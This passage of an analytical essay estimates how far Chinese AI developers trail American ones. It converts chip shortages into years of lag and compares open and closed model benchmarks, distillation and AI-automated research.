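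This is more a warning about future discoveries than a description of China's present handicap, since DeepSeek and its American rivals already use transformers. It also relies on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a twenty-thousandth of V3's total.

### Turning a chip shortage into years

Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If methods improve threefold a year, the time they need to make up for a 25-fold gap is

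$$t = \frac{\ln 25}{\ln 3} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}.$$

At Patel and Han's rate, a follower with a fixed number of chips would need 7.1 years to match what the leader can do today. At Epoch AI's tenfold best guess, it would need 1.4 years.

The follower's supply of chips also grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computing power for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a Chinese developer kept up that pace while methods improved threefold a year, its useful computing power would grow 15-fold a year and match the leader's present level in about 14 months.

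But the leader's algorithms improve too. If both sides use the same methods, the leader still has 25 times as much computing power. To make up for the whole shortage, Chinese developers would need methods 25 times as efficient as the leader's at the same time. They would have to be almost three years ahead in algorithms and keep their discoveries secret, whereas DeepSeek publishes its discoveries.

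Epoch AI sees little reason to expect such a lead, partly because American companies can afford to hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying the leader's methods doesn't close the gap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that algorithmic secrets leak in both directions, which makes a large difference between the two countries hard to sustain. Copying also takes time, because even a developer that immediately understood a rival's new method might need three months to train a model with it.

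### Why one training run can be closer than the national totals

The 25-fold gap is between everything Huawei makes in a year and everything Nvidia makes. A training run uses only part of a country's chips, and the two countries may divide theirs differently. Suppose the United States has 25 units of computing power and China has one. If a leading American company has a fifth of the American total and uses a tenth of its share for one training run, that run gets 0.5 units. If China's leading developer has 40% of the Chinese total and uses a quarter of its share for one run, that run gets 0.1 units. The American run then has five times as much computing power as the Chinese run.

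This leaves the Chinese developer with fewer chips for experiments and users, and other Chinese developers have fewer chips altogether. The strategy works best for a company with few customers, because serving customers takes chips continuously, while a training run ends after a few months.

Foreign chips narrow the gap further. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, so its success is weak evidence of what Huawei's output alone could support. Even with some foreign chips, Chinese developers were well behind in computing power in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power that year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

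### Efficiency helps followers and leaders

Better algorithms can help a follower match old achievements without helping it catch up with the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. Hardware prices determine how much computation a developer's budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that computation produces. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, any given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same budget also buys better performance (the performance effect).

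The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the leader benefits from the performance effect at the same time. Suppose a follower starts with 1 unit of useful computing power and the leader with 25, and better methods triple both amounts each year. After three years, the follower has 27 units and the leader has 675. The follower can now do what the leader could do at the start, but the leader still has 25 times as much useful computing power.

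The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power no longer helps much. In direct competition, such as trading or litigation, whoever has even a slightly better model can win most of the rewards. The leader can increase its advantage by spending more or keeping its methods secret, and can lose it by publishing its models' parameters.

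If both sides' useful computing power grows by the same constant percentage each year, this model predicts that Chinese developers would stay a fixed number of months behind the American frontier.

### The lag at the end of 2026

Recent comparisons show a lag of this kind, though its length depends on the test. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, and some open models are American.

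| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 64 days at release, 93 by December |
| Epoch AI | best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | length of tasks that open and closed models can do | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
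| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek and leading American companies | 12–18 months |

The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November. The lag then grew by one day each day because no better open model appeared. In early December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the Chinese model led it by about three months.

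Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its capabilities index, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar result from the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, even without intending to cheat.

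The same arithmetic can convert a lag into a gap in computing power. If useful computing power grows 15-fold a year, the three- or four-month lag on public tests corresponds to a gap of only about 2 to 2.5 times. The eight- to ten-month lag on private tests corresponds to a gap of 6 to 10 times, which is much closer to Epoch AI's estimate of the difference in spending. The private tests fit the prediction that computing power matters. The public tests suggest either that Chinese developers do better than their spending implies or that those tests overstate how good their models are.

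All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier. The lag between the two countries' best models is therefore probably longer than the lag between their released models.

### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distilling American models, which means giving a stronger model large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. That would be ample, since other developers have distilled R1's abilities with around 4 billion.

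Distillation, unlike a published algorithm, helps the follower much more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. Learning to reason across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning.

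A follower that relies on distillation also depends indirectly on the chips the leader used to train the stronger model. American companies could prevent much of this distillation by keeping their best models private or choosing their customers more carefully. China's lag would then probably grow, even if its own chip supply stayed the same.

### What the shortage still costs

DeepSeek's V3.2 paper says that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training rather than a better algorithm. V3.2 also often has to generate longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the paper. Longer answers take more chip time, which offsets some of the computation DeepSeek saved in training.

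Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be "actually widening". Like Liang, he founded a company that needs money and chips, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. But both also have a reason to make their models look good, and they still admit to being behind.

Chips can still matter when Chinese models trail American ones by only a short time, because that lag is measured between single models and ignores how many copies each country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold. Efficient methods let both countries run more copies, but they don't change that ratio.

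The size of this handicap depends on how much of the work AI can do, and can be estimated with Tadepalli's model of AI research. In his model, humans and AI systems divide up tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose two countries have the same number of human researchers. One country has enough chips to do the work of 100 times that many researchers. The other has 1/25 as much computing power, enough to do the work of four times that many.

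| Share of research tasks AI can do | Leader's advantage in research output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 20 times |

A 25-fold shortage of computing power hardly matters when AI can do only half the research tasks, because human researchers limit progress in both countries. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, the country with more chips gets almost the full benefit of them. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed to train models and test ideas, so it may understate the disadvantage of having fewer chips. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals have kept the lag short while people still did much of the research, and they may find this harder as AI takes over more of it.
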